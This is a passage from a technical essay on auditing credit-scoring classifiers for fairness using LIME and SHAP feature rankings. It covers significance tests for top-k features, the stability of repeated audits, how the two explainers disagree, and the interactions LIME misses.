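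In their experiments, LIME rarely selected the same features each time it explained a prediction. They explained 50 predictions repeatedly on each of four datasets, with τ = 0.8. LIME's selections were identical every time for 11 predictions on heart disease, 5 each on diabetes and customer churn, and none on mobile phone prices. For SHAP, the number ranged from 25 to 50. A global ranking should vary less because it averages many explanations, but the margin around τ would still matter.

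### Testing the top k

Statisticians have instead asked whether the data is enough to establish which features are in the top k. In *SHAP@k*, Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023) developed a method for lenders that must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. The lender chooses k (4 in their experiments), and the method samples until it has identified the k features with the highest SHAP values for that applicant.

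The method keeps a confidence interval for each feature. At each step it finds the feature in the current top k whose interval has the lowest lower end, and the feature outside the top k whose interval has the highest upper end. One version then takes more samples for only these two features. Sampling stops when the upper end for the second feature exceeds the lower end for the first by no more than a tolerance ε. On the German data, with ε = 0.005, this version needed about 28,000 queries per applicant, compared with 398,000 for a version that narrowed every interval to the same width.

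The method may return a feature that is not truly in the top k if its SHAP value is within the tolerance ε of the k-th feature's. This is harmless when a lender lists reasons for a refusal, but in an audit, if the feature is race, it could decide whether the classifier passes.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, criticize this allowance and offer tests without it. One test checks whether the top k features are correct as a set. Another finds how many of the top places are correct, in order, with a chosen error rate. It compares the first-ranked feature with every lower one, then does the same for the second, and so on, until it reaches a feature whose rank it cannot verify.

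That number is often very small. Goldwasser and Hooker used SHAP to explain a neural network's predictions for 30 applicants in the German data. For more than a quarter of the applicants, they could not verify even the first place at an error rate of 5 percent. Allowing an error rate of 20 percent raised the median number of verified places only from one to two, and no applicant had more than six. They also adapted their approach to LIME, and on Adult it verified the top two features but not the top five.

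Their formula for the sample size shows why tenth place is such a difficult cutoff. To separate features $i$ and $j$, with average contributions $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ and sampling variances $\sigma_i^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$, an auditor needs roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{z}{\phi_i - \phi_j}\right)^2\left(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2\right)$$

samples, where $z$ depends on the error rate. Halving the gap between two contributions quadruples the number of samples. In the HMDA bagging ranking, the gap between fifth and sixth place is 1.322 and the gap between tenth and eleventh is 0.007. If all the features vary equally, separating tenth from eleventh takes about 35,000 times as many samples as separating fifth from sixth.

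If an auditor sets k to the number of verified places, her verdict depends on how many samples she draws. With enough samples, the test can verify even tiny differences, so the number of verified places keeps growing until they include the sensitive attributes. The same classifier could therefore pass an audit that uses few samples and fail one that uses more. An auditor can use these tests to check whether she has identified the top ten features correctly, but not to decide whether to consider ten features or five.

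### Reporting the smallest k instead

An auditor can avoid choosing k by reporting $k^*$, the smallest k at which the classifier fails, and letting readers apply their own cutoff. The table gives $k^*$ for the five rankings, one per dataset, that Alves and colleagues published in November 2020. It also gives the probability that a random ranking would have a $k^*$ at least as low. The law-student data had only two sensitive attributes in that study.

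| Classifier | $k^*$, one attribute | Random ranking | $k^*$, two attributes | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost, Adult | 6 | 85% | 7 | 50% |
| Random forest, German credit | 1 | 15% | 8 | 34% |
| Bagging, HMDA | 9 | 70% | 12 | 39% |
| AdaBoost, Default | 2 | 17% | 10 | 18% |
| Bagging, LSAC | 2 | 35% | 10 | 82% |

Under the two-attribute rule, none of the five classifiers fails at k = 6, two fail at k = 8, four at k = 10 and all five at k = 12. Two of the four failures at k = 10 depend on the feature in tenth place, but a reader could not tell this from the verdicts at k = 10 alone.

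None of the probabilities is below 15 percent, so no single result in the table would be surprising if the features were in random order. Even on the German data, a sensitive attribute would rank first by chance 15 percent of the time. The probabilities are this high partly because two or three sensitive attributes are too few for a powerful test. Rank alone is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers use the sensitive attributes, but these figures don't show that the classifiers ignore them.

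#### Adding uncertainty

A single value of $k^*$ looks more precise than it is. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) illustrate this in *Confident Feature Ranking* with a model that predicts bicycle rentals. They drew 1,000 samples of 50 observations and ranked the features in each sample by mean absolute SHAP value. One ranking occurred in 69.4 percent of the samples, and another, with the month and working-day features in different positions, occurred in 29.1 percent.

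The method gives each feature a range of possible ranks. It compares every pair of features with paired t-tests and adjusts the results for the number of tests. The 14 Adult features require 182 one-sided tests. A feature's best possible rank is one more than the number of features that are significantly more important. Its worst possible rank is the total number of features, $d$, minus the number that are significantly less important. With 90 percent confidence, the ranges simultaneously contain the true ranks of all the features.

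An auditor can turn these ranges into a range for $k^*$. Suppose marital status ranks between third and fifth, race between fourth and eighth, and sex between fifth and ninth.

- Under the one-attribute rule, $k^*$ is between 3 and 5, the lowest of the three best ranks and the lowest of the three worst.
- Under the two-attribute rule, $k^*$ is between 4 and 8, the second lowest of each.

At k = 10, the classifier fails under both rules despite the uncertainty. At k = 6, it fails under the one-attribute rule, but the verdict under the two-attribute rule is unresolved, so the auditor needs to explain more predictions. For the decision tree that uses only five features, each of the nine unused features would have a rank range of about 6 to 14, which would show the auditor that sex could be in the top ten because of noise.

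Neuhof and Benjamini also define a set that contains all of the true top k with high confidence. It includes every feature whose best possible rank is k or better, so it may have more than k members. An auditor should be careful about applying the count rule to this set, because smaller samples widen the ranges and enlarge the set, which makes the classifier more likely to fail when the auditor knows less about it. If the auditor instead counts only the attributes whose worst possible rank is k or better, smaller samples make the classifier more likely to pass.

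The method requires importance scores that are averages of independent values, so it would suit mean absolute LIME coefficients from a random sample but not the explanations that submodular pick selects. In simulations, its ranges were also wider than necessary, containing all the true ranks almost 100 percent of the time instead of the intended 90 percent. Goldwasser and Hooker attribute this to the correction for so many pairwise tests. On the German data, their own method usually verified more places.

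A range for $k^*$ would still leave out the size of the contributions, so an auditor should print these alongside it.

Reporting $k^*$ also describes a repair in more detail than a second verdict would. After LimeOut's repair, the HMDA classifier had no sensitive attributes in its top 15. For the German random forest, $k^*$ under the one-attribute rule rose from 1 to 5. In the law-student classifier, the repair moved race from second place to sixth but left sex in tenth, so $k^*$ rose from 2 to 6 under the one-attribute rule and stayed at 10 under the two-attribute rule.

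## Whether repeated audits agree

Two auditors can reach different verdicts even if they use the same dataset, list of sensitive attributes, k and count rule. LIME generates new altered records every time it runs, and the auditors will usually explain predictions for different people. If they retrain the classifier instead of auditing one fixed copy, a new split between training and test data changes the model. They may also choose different explainers, or different settings for the same explainer.

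When audits of the same classifier differ because they used different altered records or different people, the difference is sampling error. A retrained classifier, however, may rely more on sex than the old one did, especially if correlated features let it use one input in place of another, so the two audits could disagree and both be right. An auditor who wants to judge the model a lender actually uses should keep that model fixed, while one who wants to judge how the lender builds models should retrain many times. LIME and SHAP measure different quantities, so disagreement between them is not sampling error either.

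### Fifty audits at each sample size

In August 2021, Alves and colleagues ran FixOut's audit 50 times at each of several sample sizes, with k = 10 and the one-attribute rule. The altered records varied between repetitions, and with random sampling so did the people. Alves and colleagues do not state whether they also retrained the classifier each time. These are the numbers of unfair verdicts on the German credit data:

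| Explainer and selection | 5 people (0.5%) | 10 people (1%) | 50 people (5%) | 100 people (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, random sampling | 38 | 38 | 47 | 50 |
| LIME, submodular pick | 47 | 47 | 50 | 50 |
| SHAP, random sampling | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| SHAP, submodular pick | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

They do not name the classifier, but the counts for 50 people are the same as those they report for logistic regression in their tests of FIND-K.

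If the 20 features were in random order, about 45 of the 50 audits would return an unfair verdict. LIME with random sampling returned well under 45 with five or ten people. At 38 unfair verdicts, two audits picked from the 50 agree 63 percent of the time, while two random rankings would agree 81 percent of the time because most random rankings lead to an unfair verdict. High agreement is therefore not much of an achievement on this dataset.

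The results for 100 people are harder to attribute to chance, because fifty independent random rankings would all fail only 0.4 percent of the time. So under these settings, at least one sensitive attribute reliably ranks in the top half of the features.

The figures for the smallest samples may include a copying error. With SHAP and random sampling, the average contributions of all three sensitive attributes are the same to three decimal places for five people as for ten, although totals over ten people should be about twice as large.

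Alves and colleagues chose a sample of 50 people for later experiments with the German data. At that size, 3 of the 50 LIME audits with random sampling still returned a fair verdict for the logistic regression. For the bagging classifier, LIME with random sampling returned 33 unfair verdicts and 17 fair ones in the FIND-K tests, where k averaged 10.0. Two of those audits picked at random would agree only 54 percent of the time.

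On the Adult data, random rankings would produce 49 or 50 unfair verdicts in 50 audits. LIME with random sampling produced 46, 48, 49 and 45 as the sample grew from 0.1 to 5 percent of the data. Five audits passed even with the largest sample, which had about 1,600 people, enough that the choice of people was a minor source of error. Retraining could explain this, as could sensitive attributes whose positive and negative coefficients nearly cancel. The law-student data can't show whether repeated audits agree, because its classifiers had to fail at k = 10 whatever their rankings.

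### Stable verdicts and unstable ranks

With 50 people from the German data, all four combinations of explainer and selection method gave at least 47 unfair verdicts. They gave very different reasons. These are the ranks of the three sensitive attributes, with 1 as the top place:

| Attribute | LIME, random sampling | LIME, submodular pick | SHAP, random sampling | SHAP, submodular pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
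| Sex | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Telephone | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Foreign worker | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The published ranks start at 0, so foreign worker is listed as 8 with random sampling and 0 with submodular pick. Sex and telephone share seventh place in one column, so the ranks must summarize the 50 repetitions, but Alves and colleagues do not explain how.

Changing only how LIME's sample was chosen moved the "foreign worker" attribute from ninth place to first and raised its average contribution from 1.08 to 3.29. Its rank also varied with the number of people sampled. With random sampling, it ranked third with five people, tenth with ten, ninth with 50 and seventh with 100.

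Some of this movement is hard to explain by sampling error. With submodular pick, the foreign-worker contribution per person stays near 0.07 at every sample size, but with random sampling it climbs from 0.008 to 0.033 as the sample grows. A larger random sample should make an average more precise, not steadily higher, so something else may have differed between the sample sizes.

Auditors could thus agree that a classifier is unfair but disagree about which attribute is the problem, with one warning the lender about sex and another about foreign-worker status. FixOut's weighted repair could also give them different replacements for the classifier. Reporting $k^*$, the smallest k at which the classifier fails, would not reveal the disagreement unless the auditor also named the attribute at that rank. Going by the table, $k^*$ is 1 for three of the four procedures, but those three do not all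 rank the same attribute first.

### Why LIME and SHAP disagree

The audits disagree most clearly on the mortgage classifiers, which all passed with LIME and failed with SHAP. For the bagging classifier, LIME's top ten features included ethnicity but not race or sex, while SHAP's included race and sex but not ethnicity. SHAP is not always stricter, though. In the same 2020 study by Alves and colleagues, three of the four classifiers trained on the Taiwanese credit card data passed with SHAP.

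The mortgage comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explainer, because the researchers also changed how they selected people between the two studies. Their 2021 results for law students compare LIME and SHAP using the same selection methods and sample sizes. When they explained a random 10 percent of the data, sex ranked tenth with LIME and second with SHAP, while race ranked seventh with LIME and fourth with SHAP. The contribution of race was eight times as large as that of sex with LIME, whereas the two were nearly equal in size with SHAP.

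Part of the disagreement follows from what the explainers measure. Suppose an attribute has two values, a share $p$ of people have the more common one, and having it adds $\delta$ to everyone's approval probability. As before, LIME's coefficient is $+\delta$ for the majority and $-\delta$ for the minority. SHAP compares each person with the population average. If the reference records come from the same population, the SHAP value is $(1-p)\delta$ for the majority and $-p\delta$ for the minority. The two ways of combining explanations then give:

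| Score per person | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | $\delta$ | $2p(1-p)\,\delta$ |
| Signed average | $(2p-1)\,\delta$ | 0 |

If a classifier relied equally on foreign worker and telephone in the German data, LIME's mean absolute values for the two attributes would be equal. SHAP's would be nearly seven times as large for telephone, because it divides the applicants far more evenly. For the same reliance, SHAP therefore gives larger values to attributes that divide people more evenly. This fits the low SHAP rank of foreign worker and the high SHAP rank of sex among law students, who were more evenly divided by sex than by race.

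Averaging signed contributions is a worse problem, because with SHAP the average is zero however heavily the classifier relies on the attribute. FixOut's published SHAP contributions appear to be signed totals, yet they are not zero. This could partly reflect differences between the people explained and the reference records. An auditor who uses SHAP should combine absolute values instead.

Neither scale is wrong, but LIME's suits a process-fairness audit better, because a heavy penalty on a minority is no more acceptable when the minority is small. SHAP, however, can better preserve an effect confined to a small group, as the example of self-employed women showed.

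A comparison outside lending suggests that the two explainers can produce nearly unrelated rankings. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) applied both to the same neural network that detects attacks in network traffic. The correlation between the rankings was −0.137, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Features of network traffic obey strict rules that LIME's altered records often break, so the two may disagree less on a lender's data.

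### Whether LIME is the more stable explainer

In the German credit results that Alves and colleagues reported in 2021, LIME's rankings were less stable than SHAP's. With random sampling, the rank of sex ranged from third to tenth with LIME as the sample size changed, but only from first to second with SHAP. Telephone ranged from fourth to tenth with LIME and from sixth to eighth with SHAP. Alves and colleagues nevertheless concluded that LIME seemed more stable than SHAP, whatever the sampling method and sample size.

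The law-student data fits the claim better. LIME ranked sex tenth at every sample size, while its SHAP rank changed from fourth to second. But the table lists only ten places, so it would not show a fall below tenth. Alves and colleagues also call LIME more stable for text classifiers, but there they mean that the contributions of all the words they tracked fell after repair.

More recently, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measured how much explanations vary when the explainer is rerun on the same classifier and the same people. They ran each explainer 50 times on each of 50 predictions, giving LIME and SHAP the same number of samples. For each feature, they estimated the distribution of its contribution over the 50 runs. They then measured the distance between features' distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).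 An explanation is k-stable, where k is the largest number of top-ranked features whose distributions are all at least 0.9 apart.

| Dataset (random forest) | SHAP at least as stable as LIME | LIME at least as stable as SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | 100% of predictions | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% |
| Heart disease | 74% | 36% |
| Mobile phone prices | 96% | 16% |

The rows can add up to more than 100 percent because of ties. On the churn and diabetes datasets, SHAP returned practically the same numbers every time. Results for three other kinds of classifier were similar.

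Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, instead varied the records by adding random noise of about 3 percent to people's numerical features. They then measured how much the explanations changed, giving more weight to the most important features. A score of 1 means no change. For four classifiers trained on the original German credit data, SHAP scored between 0.89 and 0.97 and LIME between 0.64 and 0.79.

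That comparison is somewhat biased toward SHAP, because Văduva and colleagues used an exact version for tree-based models that has no sampling noise, whereas FixOut needed a version that works with any classifier. SHAP was still more stable in the fairer comparison by Conti and colleagues. Both experiments tested explanations of single predictions, so they do not show that SHAP's global rankings are more stable. They do give an auditor good reason not to choose LIME for its stability. But stability alone is not enough reason to choose SHAP, since an explainer that returned the same wrong numbers every time would be perfectly stable.

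Training choices can change stability too. When Văduva and colleagues balanced an employee dataset with synthetic records, as FixOut does before training, the SHAP stability score for one classifier fell from about 0.94 to 0.70. For a random forest on German credit, the score only fell from 0.97 to 0.96.

### The chance that two features swap

Suppose an audit uses k = 10 and the one-attribute rule. In the true ranking, housing is tenth, with a mean absolute coefficient of 0.030, and sex is eleventh, with 0.027. No other sensitive attribute ranks near the top. If sampling error puts sex above housing, the verdict changes from fair to unfair.

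For each person explained, the auditor can subtract the absolute coefficient for sex from the one for housing. Let these differences have a mean of $\Delta = 0.003$ and a standard deviation of $s = 0.020$. With $n$ randomly chosen people, the standard error of the average difference is $s/\sqrt{n}$, and the chance of a swap is approximately

$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{s}\right),$$

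where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| People explained | Standard error | Chance of a swap | Chance that two audits disagree | Chance of a swap if the gap were 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.004 | 22.7% | 35.0% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 0.002 | 6.7% | 12.5% | 30.9% |
| 400 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 15.9% |

With 100 people, about one audit in 15 gets the order wrong. Cutting the gap to a third makes that nearly one in three.

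The auditor does not know the true gap, only the one she observed, and a second audit would have its own error. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, allow for both errors by doubling the variance. If her audit of 100 people finds a gap of 0.003, the chance that a rerun would reverse the order is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.003}{\sqrt{2}\times 0.002}\right) \approx 14\%.$$

To reduce it to 5 percent, she would need to explain about 240 people, assuming that the observed gap stayed the same.

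The standard deviation of 0.020 includes both real differences between people and LIME's own noise. If LIME's noise accounts for a quarter of the variance, removing all of it would lower the chance of a swap in an audit of 100 people from 6.7 to 4.2 percent. Explaining a few hundred more people would lower it more.

If each auditor also retrains the classifier, and the gap varies between the retrained models with a standard deviation of 0.003, the chance that sex outranks housing rises to 20 percent with 100 people. With an unlimited number of people, it would still be 16 percent, because sex really does outrank housing in 16 percent of the models, so no improvement to the explanations would make the verdicts agree.

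### Measuring and reducing LIME's instability

The simplest check is to run LIME again. In a test on breast cancer data, Zhou and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on one prediction from a 500-tree random forest, with 1,000 altered records per run. Each run selected five features, but only three features appeared consistently, and even their order varied. The classifier and the record stayed the same, so the altered records caused all the variation. Some of it comes from random draws within bins, as *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out.

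Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose two measures for repeated runs. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. If $F_a$ and $F_b$ are the sets selected in runs $a$ and $b$, and each contains $p$ features, the share for that pair is

$$\frac{|F_a \cap F_b|}{p}.$$

The Variables Stability Index checks whether repeated LIME runs select the same features, and the Coefficients Stability Index checks whether a feature's coefficients are statistically equal across runs. An auditor needs both, because the Variables Stability Index is always 100 percent if LIME keeps every feature.

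She could also apply the first index to the top ten lists from repeated audits, but a high score would not guarantee the same verdict. Two lists that share nine features score 90 percent, and the tenth could be sex in one and housing in the other. Reporting how often each sensitive attribute reaches the top k is more useful for the count rule.

More altered records reduce LIME's noise, and S-LIME decides how many to use. It builds the explanation one feature at a time with the lasso. At each step, it compares the two candidates most strongly correlated with whatever part of the classifier's output remains unexplained, and estimates the chance $q$ that a rerun would reverse their order. If $q$ is above a chosen limit $\alpha$, it increases the number of records from $n$ to

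$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_q}\right)^2,$$

where $Z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $q$. With 1,000 records, a 20 percent chance of reversal and a limit of 5 percent, S-LIME would start again with about 3,800. It also needs a maximum, because two equally important features might never separate.

Adjusting the kernel width can also make LIME more stable. *OptiLIME* (2020) searches for the most stable width that still gives a relevant local explanation, using $R^2$ to measure fit. The search requires many runs of LIME, and changing the width also changes what the coefficients describe.

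Tan, Tian and Li (2023) attribute LIME's instability in *GLIME* to the tiny weights given to altered records. With the default settings for images, a record with half of its 20 segments removed gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$, so almost all queries are wasted. One version of GLIME generates nearby records more often and weights all records equally. It approaches the same explanation as LIME with far fewer records. On images, the top 20 segments from two runs of LIME overlapped by only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 records, while GLIME was stable with 200 to 400.

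An auditor of tabular data should expect a smaller improvement. LIME's default kernel for tables never gives a record a weight below 0.41, so it does not have the problem GLIME was mainly designed to solve. GLIME could help more if the auditor narrowed the kernel to look for effects on small groups.

There is less evidence for Green LIME, which chooses altered records by experimental design. Stadler and colleagues compared it with LIME on a regression problem with one feature, running each method 100 times at 11 points with only ten records per run. Green LIME had a lower average error at ten of the points, and its coefficients varied less. The test left out binning and feature selection and depended on a well-chosen kernel width.

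All of these methods concern the explanation of a single prediction. The next table shows which sources of variation they and other measures reduce in an audit:

| Measure | Altered records | People explained | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| More altered records, S-LIME, GLIME or Green LIME | Reduces | No effect | No effect |
| Explaining more randomly chosen people | Reduces | Reduces | No effect |
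| Averaging rankings over many retrained models | Reduces | Reduces, if the people also change | Reduces |

None of them settles a disagreement between LIME and SHAP. The table omits fixing LIME's random seed because that makes the output repeatable but not more accurate. If the first run ranked sex tenth by chance, every later run with the same seed and the same people would too.

Repeatability can also depend on how LIME generates its altered records. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found that standard LIME selected the same top features on every run in 6 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. After they changed the sampling and corrected altered records that broke the rules of network traffic, such as a record with settings that only another protocol uses, the average overlap between runs in those six cases fell from 1 to 0.575.

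## Whether a high rank means real dependence

Auditors can reduce chance variation by explaining decisions about more people and using more altered records for each. LIME's coefficients then settle on fixed values, but these values can still misdescribe the classifier. Sex could be missing from the top ten every time the audit is repeated, even if the model uses it in almost every decision.

Garreau and von Luxburg derived formulas for these values that apply when LIME keeps every feature and uses no ridge penalty. The formulas show which classifiers LIME describes correctly and where it goes wrong.

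### Where LIME gets the answer right

Suppose the classifier's output is linear, so that feature $j$ adds $\lambda_j x_j$ to it. Let $m_b$ be the feature's average value among altered records in bin $b$, let $b^*$ be the person's own bin, and let there be $p$ bins. The coefficient settles on

$$w_j = \lambda_j\left(m_{b^*} - \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b \neq b^*} m_b\right).$$

The factor in brackets depends on the person's bin. For an attribute with two values coded 0 and 1, such as sex, the factor is 1 or −1, so LIME recovers the effect exactly.

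For a numerical attribute such as age, the factor can be zero. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear model of ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10. With four bins, a value of 1 falls in the bin from 0 to 5, whose mean is 2.5. The means of the other three bins average −0.83, so the factor is the difference, 3.33. With five bins, the same value falls in the middle bin, whose mean is 0, and the means of the other four also average 0. In their experiment, changing from four bins to five made all ten coefficients nearly vanish, although the model and the person were the same. A global ranking is less vulnerable because people in the outer bins still get large coefficients.

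Their proof that LIME ignores unused features is more useful to an auditor. If a coefficient is too large to be sampling noise, the classifier must use that feature for at least some of the altered records. But a high rank is weaker evidence than such a coefficient, because some feature has to fill each place in the ranking. For the decision tree that used only five features, noise alone decided sixth place and below. An auditor who finds sex in tenth place should first check that its average absolute coefficient is larger than noise would produce.

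The reverse inference fails, since a coefficient near zero does not show that the classifier ignores the feature.

### An interaction that LIME misses

A hypothetical lender's model has 14 features, each with two equally common values. The model uses only sex and region, approving men in the north and women in the south and refusing everyone else. Changing an applicant's recorded sex always reverses the decision, so the true effect of sex has a magnitude of 1 for everyone.

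When LIME explains the approval of a man from the north, each changed feature multiplies a record's weight by $q = \exp(-1/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. The 12 unused features affect all four kinds of altered record equally, so they drop out of the calculation.

| Altered record | Output | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Man, north | 1 | $1$ |
| Man, south | 0 | $q$ |
| Woman, north | 0 | $q$ |
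| Woman, south | 1 | $q^2$ |

The coefficient for sex is the weighted average for men minus the weighted average for women:

$$w_{\text{sex}} = \frac{1}{1+q} - \frac{q^2}{q+q^2} = \frac{1-q}{1+q}.$$

| Kernel width | $q$ | Coefficient for sex | Combined weight of 5,000 altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 4,844 |
| 2.81 (default) | 0.938 | 0.032 | 3,229 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.245 | 233 |
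| 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.762 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.999 | 0.3 |

At the default width, the coefficient is about a thirtieth of the true effect because, as with the lender Ash, the opposite effects in the two regions nearly cancel. More altered records would not help, because the linear model has no term for the combination of sex and region. Its $R^2$ score would be about 0.002, but a global ranking does not show $R^2$ scores.

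A narrow kernel gives the right answer in theory, but at a width of 0.5 the 5,000 altered records together weigh less than two copies of the applicant's own record. The coefficient is then mostly noise, and the package's ridge penalty pulls it toward zero. Garreau and von Luxburg write that every coefficient vanishes as the width shrinks. That is true with the penalty, but their formula omits it, and under that formula the coefficient for this model tends to 1. They recommend wide kernels and consider the default satisfactory, but for this lender, following their advice would produce a stable coefficient that is far too small.

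Sex and region would still rank first and second by mean absolute coefficient here, because nothing else affects the output. The ranking fails once other features have small effects. Suppose the model instead starts at a probability of 0.05, adds 0.40 if sex and region match in the same way, and adds 0.05 for each favorable value among ten other features. It approves anyone who reaches 0.50.

| Feature | Size of LIME coefficient (default width) | Change in probability when only this feature changes | Decisions reversed |
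|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten other features | 0.050 | 0.05 | about 1% |
| Sex | 0.013 | 0.40 | about 99% |

The last column assumes that the applicants' features are independent of one another. Sex and region tie for eleventh place, so LimeOut's audit with k = 10 would classify this model as fair under either count rule.

#### Checking for interactions

The kernel width affects LIME's explanation only when features interact. If a classifier adds up a separate effect for each feature, even a nonlinear one, the width cancels out of Garreau and von Luxburg's formula. This cancellation depends on how the LIME package measures distance. In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), their earlier analysis of a simplified LIME, the width changed the size of the coefficients even for a linear model, and they advised readers not to attach much importance to the values.

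An auditor can look for interactions by running LIME again with a different width. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, did this with a random forest trained on 80 percent of the German credit data. When they explained its predictions for the remaining applicants at one width and at half that width, 20 percent of the coefficients changed sign. Random variation between runs may explain some of these changes, particularly among coefficients near zero.

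### Thresholds, flat regions and impossible records

Binning can hide how the treatment of men and women depends on income. Suppose a lender approves men who earn at least $62,000 and women who earn at least $72,000. Both thresholds are in LIME's top income bin, which starts at $60,000. Suppose also that 20 percent of the altered incomes in that bin fall between the thresholds. With 14 features and the default width, the results are:

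| Applicant's income | Size of true effect of sex | Size of LIME's coefficient for sex |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0 | 0.049 |
| $65,000 | 1 | 0.052 |
| $200,000 | 0 | 0.052 |

Smaller bins would separate the second applicant from the third but would do little to raise his coefficient, because the wide kernel would still average over everyone else's income.

LIME can also attribute a decision to sex when sex made no difference to it. Suppose a model approves only men in the north. A man from the south is refused whatever his recorded sex, but at the same width his coefficient for sex is 0.48, although the true effect is 0. A man from the north gets a coefficient of 0.52, and the true effect for him is 1. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same error in decision trees, where a feature can get a large coefficient even if the output is constant around the person. They expect the error to be less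 visible when there are many features. It is less serious for a global audit, because the model does use sex for other applicants.

Impossible altered records can be common. *FairLay-ML* (2024), which presents a tool for finding and repairing model unfairness, includes a chart of the census data in which no woman has the relationship "husband". About a third of the people in the data are women and about 40 percent are husbands. LIME draws each feature independently, so roughly 13 percent of its altered records are female husbands. The classifier was trained on no such people, but its outputs for them still count toward the coefficient for sex.

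Knab and colleagues also trace unfaithful explanations to unsuitable altered records and to linear models that are too simple.

### Tests in which the true dependence is known

These examples are invented, and they don't show how often LIME goes wrong. Measuring that requires a classifier whose dependence is already known. Otherwise, a bad score could be the fault of either the explanation or the classifier, as Rahnama (2023) argues in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. He prefers to test explainers on models simple enough that their true weights can be read directly, though he thinks this approach has limits too.

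Ribeiro and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2016. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, using at most ten words per review. LIME, also limited to ten words per review, found more than 90 percent of the words the models used. This is a good result, but a logistic regression is close to the best case for LIME. The test also didn't measure whether LIME put the words in the right order.

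They also simulated users who distrusted certain features. In each run, they marked a random 25 percent of the features as untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated user could not see whether it changed, so she removed the untrustworthy features from LIME's linear model and checked whether that model's prediction changed. Over 100 runs, she judged predictions more accurately with LIME than with any of three alternatives, for all four types of classifier and both sets of reviews.

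This experiment resembles a fairness audit, with untrustworthy features in place of sensitive attributes. But the simulated user relied on the size of the contributions, not their rank. The researchers determined which predictions were really untrustworthy by removing the untrustworthy features and checking whether the classifier's output changed.

In another simulation, the researchers planted ten meaningless features. In the training data, each appeared in 10 percent of the examples in one class and 20 percent in the other, so a classifier could learn to rely on it. In the test data, each was equally common in both classes. The researchers trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points on the validation data but by at least 5 points on the test data. The simulated user marked any planted feature that appeared in the explanations and chose the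 forest with fewer suspect predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick chose the better forest most often. This shows that LIME can help compare two models, which is easier than judging one model against a fixed cutoff.

#### A harder test

Amoukou and Brunel tested LIME on formulas that switch between different sets of features. The simplest is

$$f(X) = \begin{cases} X_1 + X_2 & \text{if } X_6 \leq 0,\\ X_3 + X_4 & \text{if } X_6 > 0. \end{cases}$$

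All the features are independent. For a person with a negative $X_6$, only $X_1$ and $X_2$ contribute to the sum, so a good explanation should rank them above $X_3$, $X_4$ and the unused $X_5$. The researchers left the switching feature out of the scoring and counted how many of the active features each method put in its top places. The table gives averages over 50 runs. The last column, which is not in their paper, gives the score expected from choosing features at random.

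| Formula | LIME | SHAP | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear within each region | 53% | 41% | 40% |
| Squares and square roots | 43% | 30% | 33% |
| Products of features | 44% | 44% | 50% |

LIME, at its default settings, and SHAP both did about as well as chance. The researchers calculated the SHAP values exactly, so SHAP's low scores are not due to sampling noise.

Amoukou and Brunel designed this test to demonstrate their own method, which divides people into regions and measures importance within each. Their method found 97, 86 and 67 percent of the active features. The test is also stricter than a global audit needs, because when LIME assigns importance to $X_3$ for a person whose output depends on $X_1$ and $X_2$, the formula still uses $X_3$ for other people. But LimeOut adds up these individual contributions, so errors in their sizes can also make the order of the ranking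 wrong.

#### Recent benchmarks

Two studies from June 2026 had mixed results. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) tested explanations of neural networks trained on three kinds of synthetic data, with ten runs of each. It scored how faithfully each explanation ranked the features:

| Synthetic data | Random explanation | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
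| Linear | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Non-linear | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Piecewise | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

LIME clearly beat random explanations on two of the datasets. Its advantage was smallest on the non-linear data, where the confidence intervals overlapped. Rahnama's objection applies here, because a network may not have learned the rule that generated its training data.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested explanations on groups of models that predict about equally well. On its rank-based measure of faithfulness, where random explanations score about 0, LIME scored 0.71 on California house prices. On wine quality, LIME scored 0.31 and SHAP scored 0.29. The wine data has 11 correlated chemical measurements.

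LIME therefore does well when features contribute separately and much worse when they interact or are correlated. An auditor with black-box access does not know in advance which of these cases applies.

### Changing only the sensitive attribute

She can avoid this problem by testing for dependence directly. For each of $n$ people, she submits the real record, changes only the sensitive attribute from $a_i$ to $a_i'$, and submits it again. If $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's decision, the share of decisions that change is

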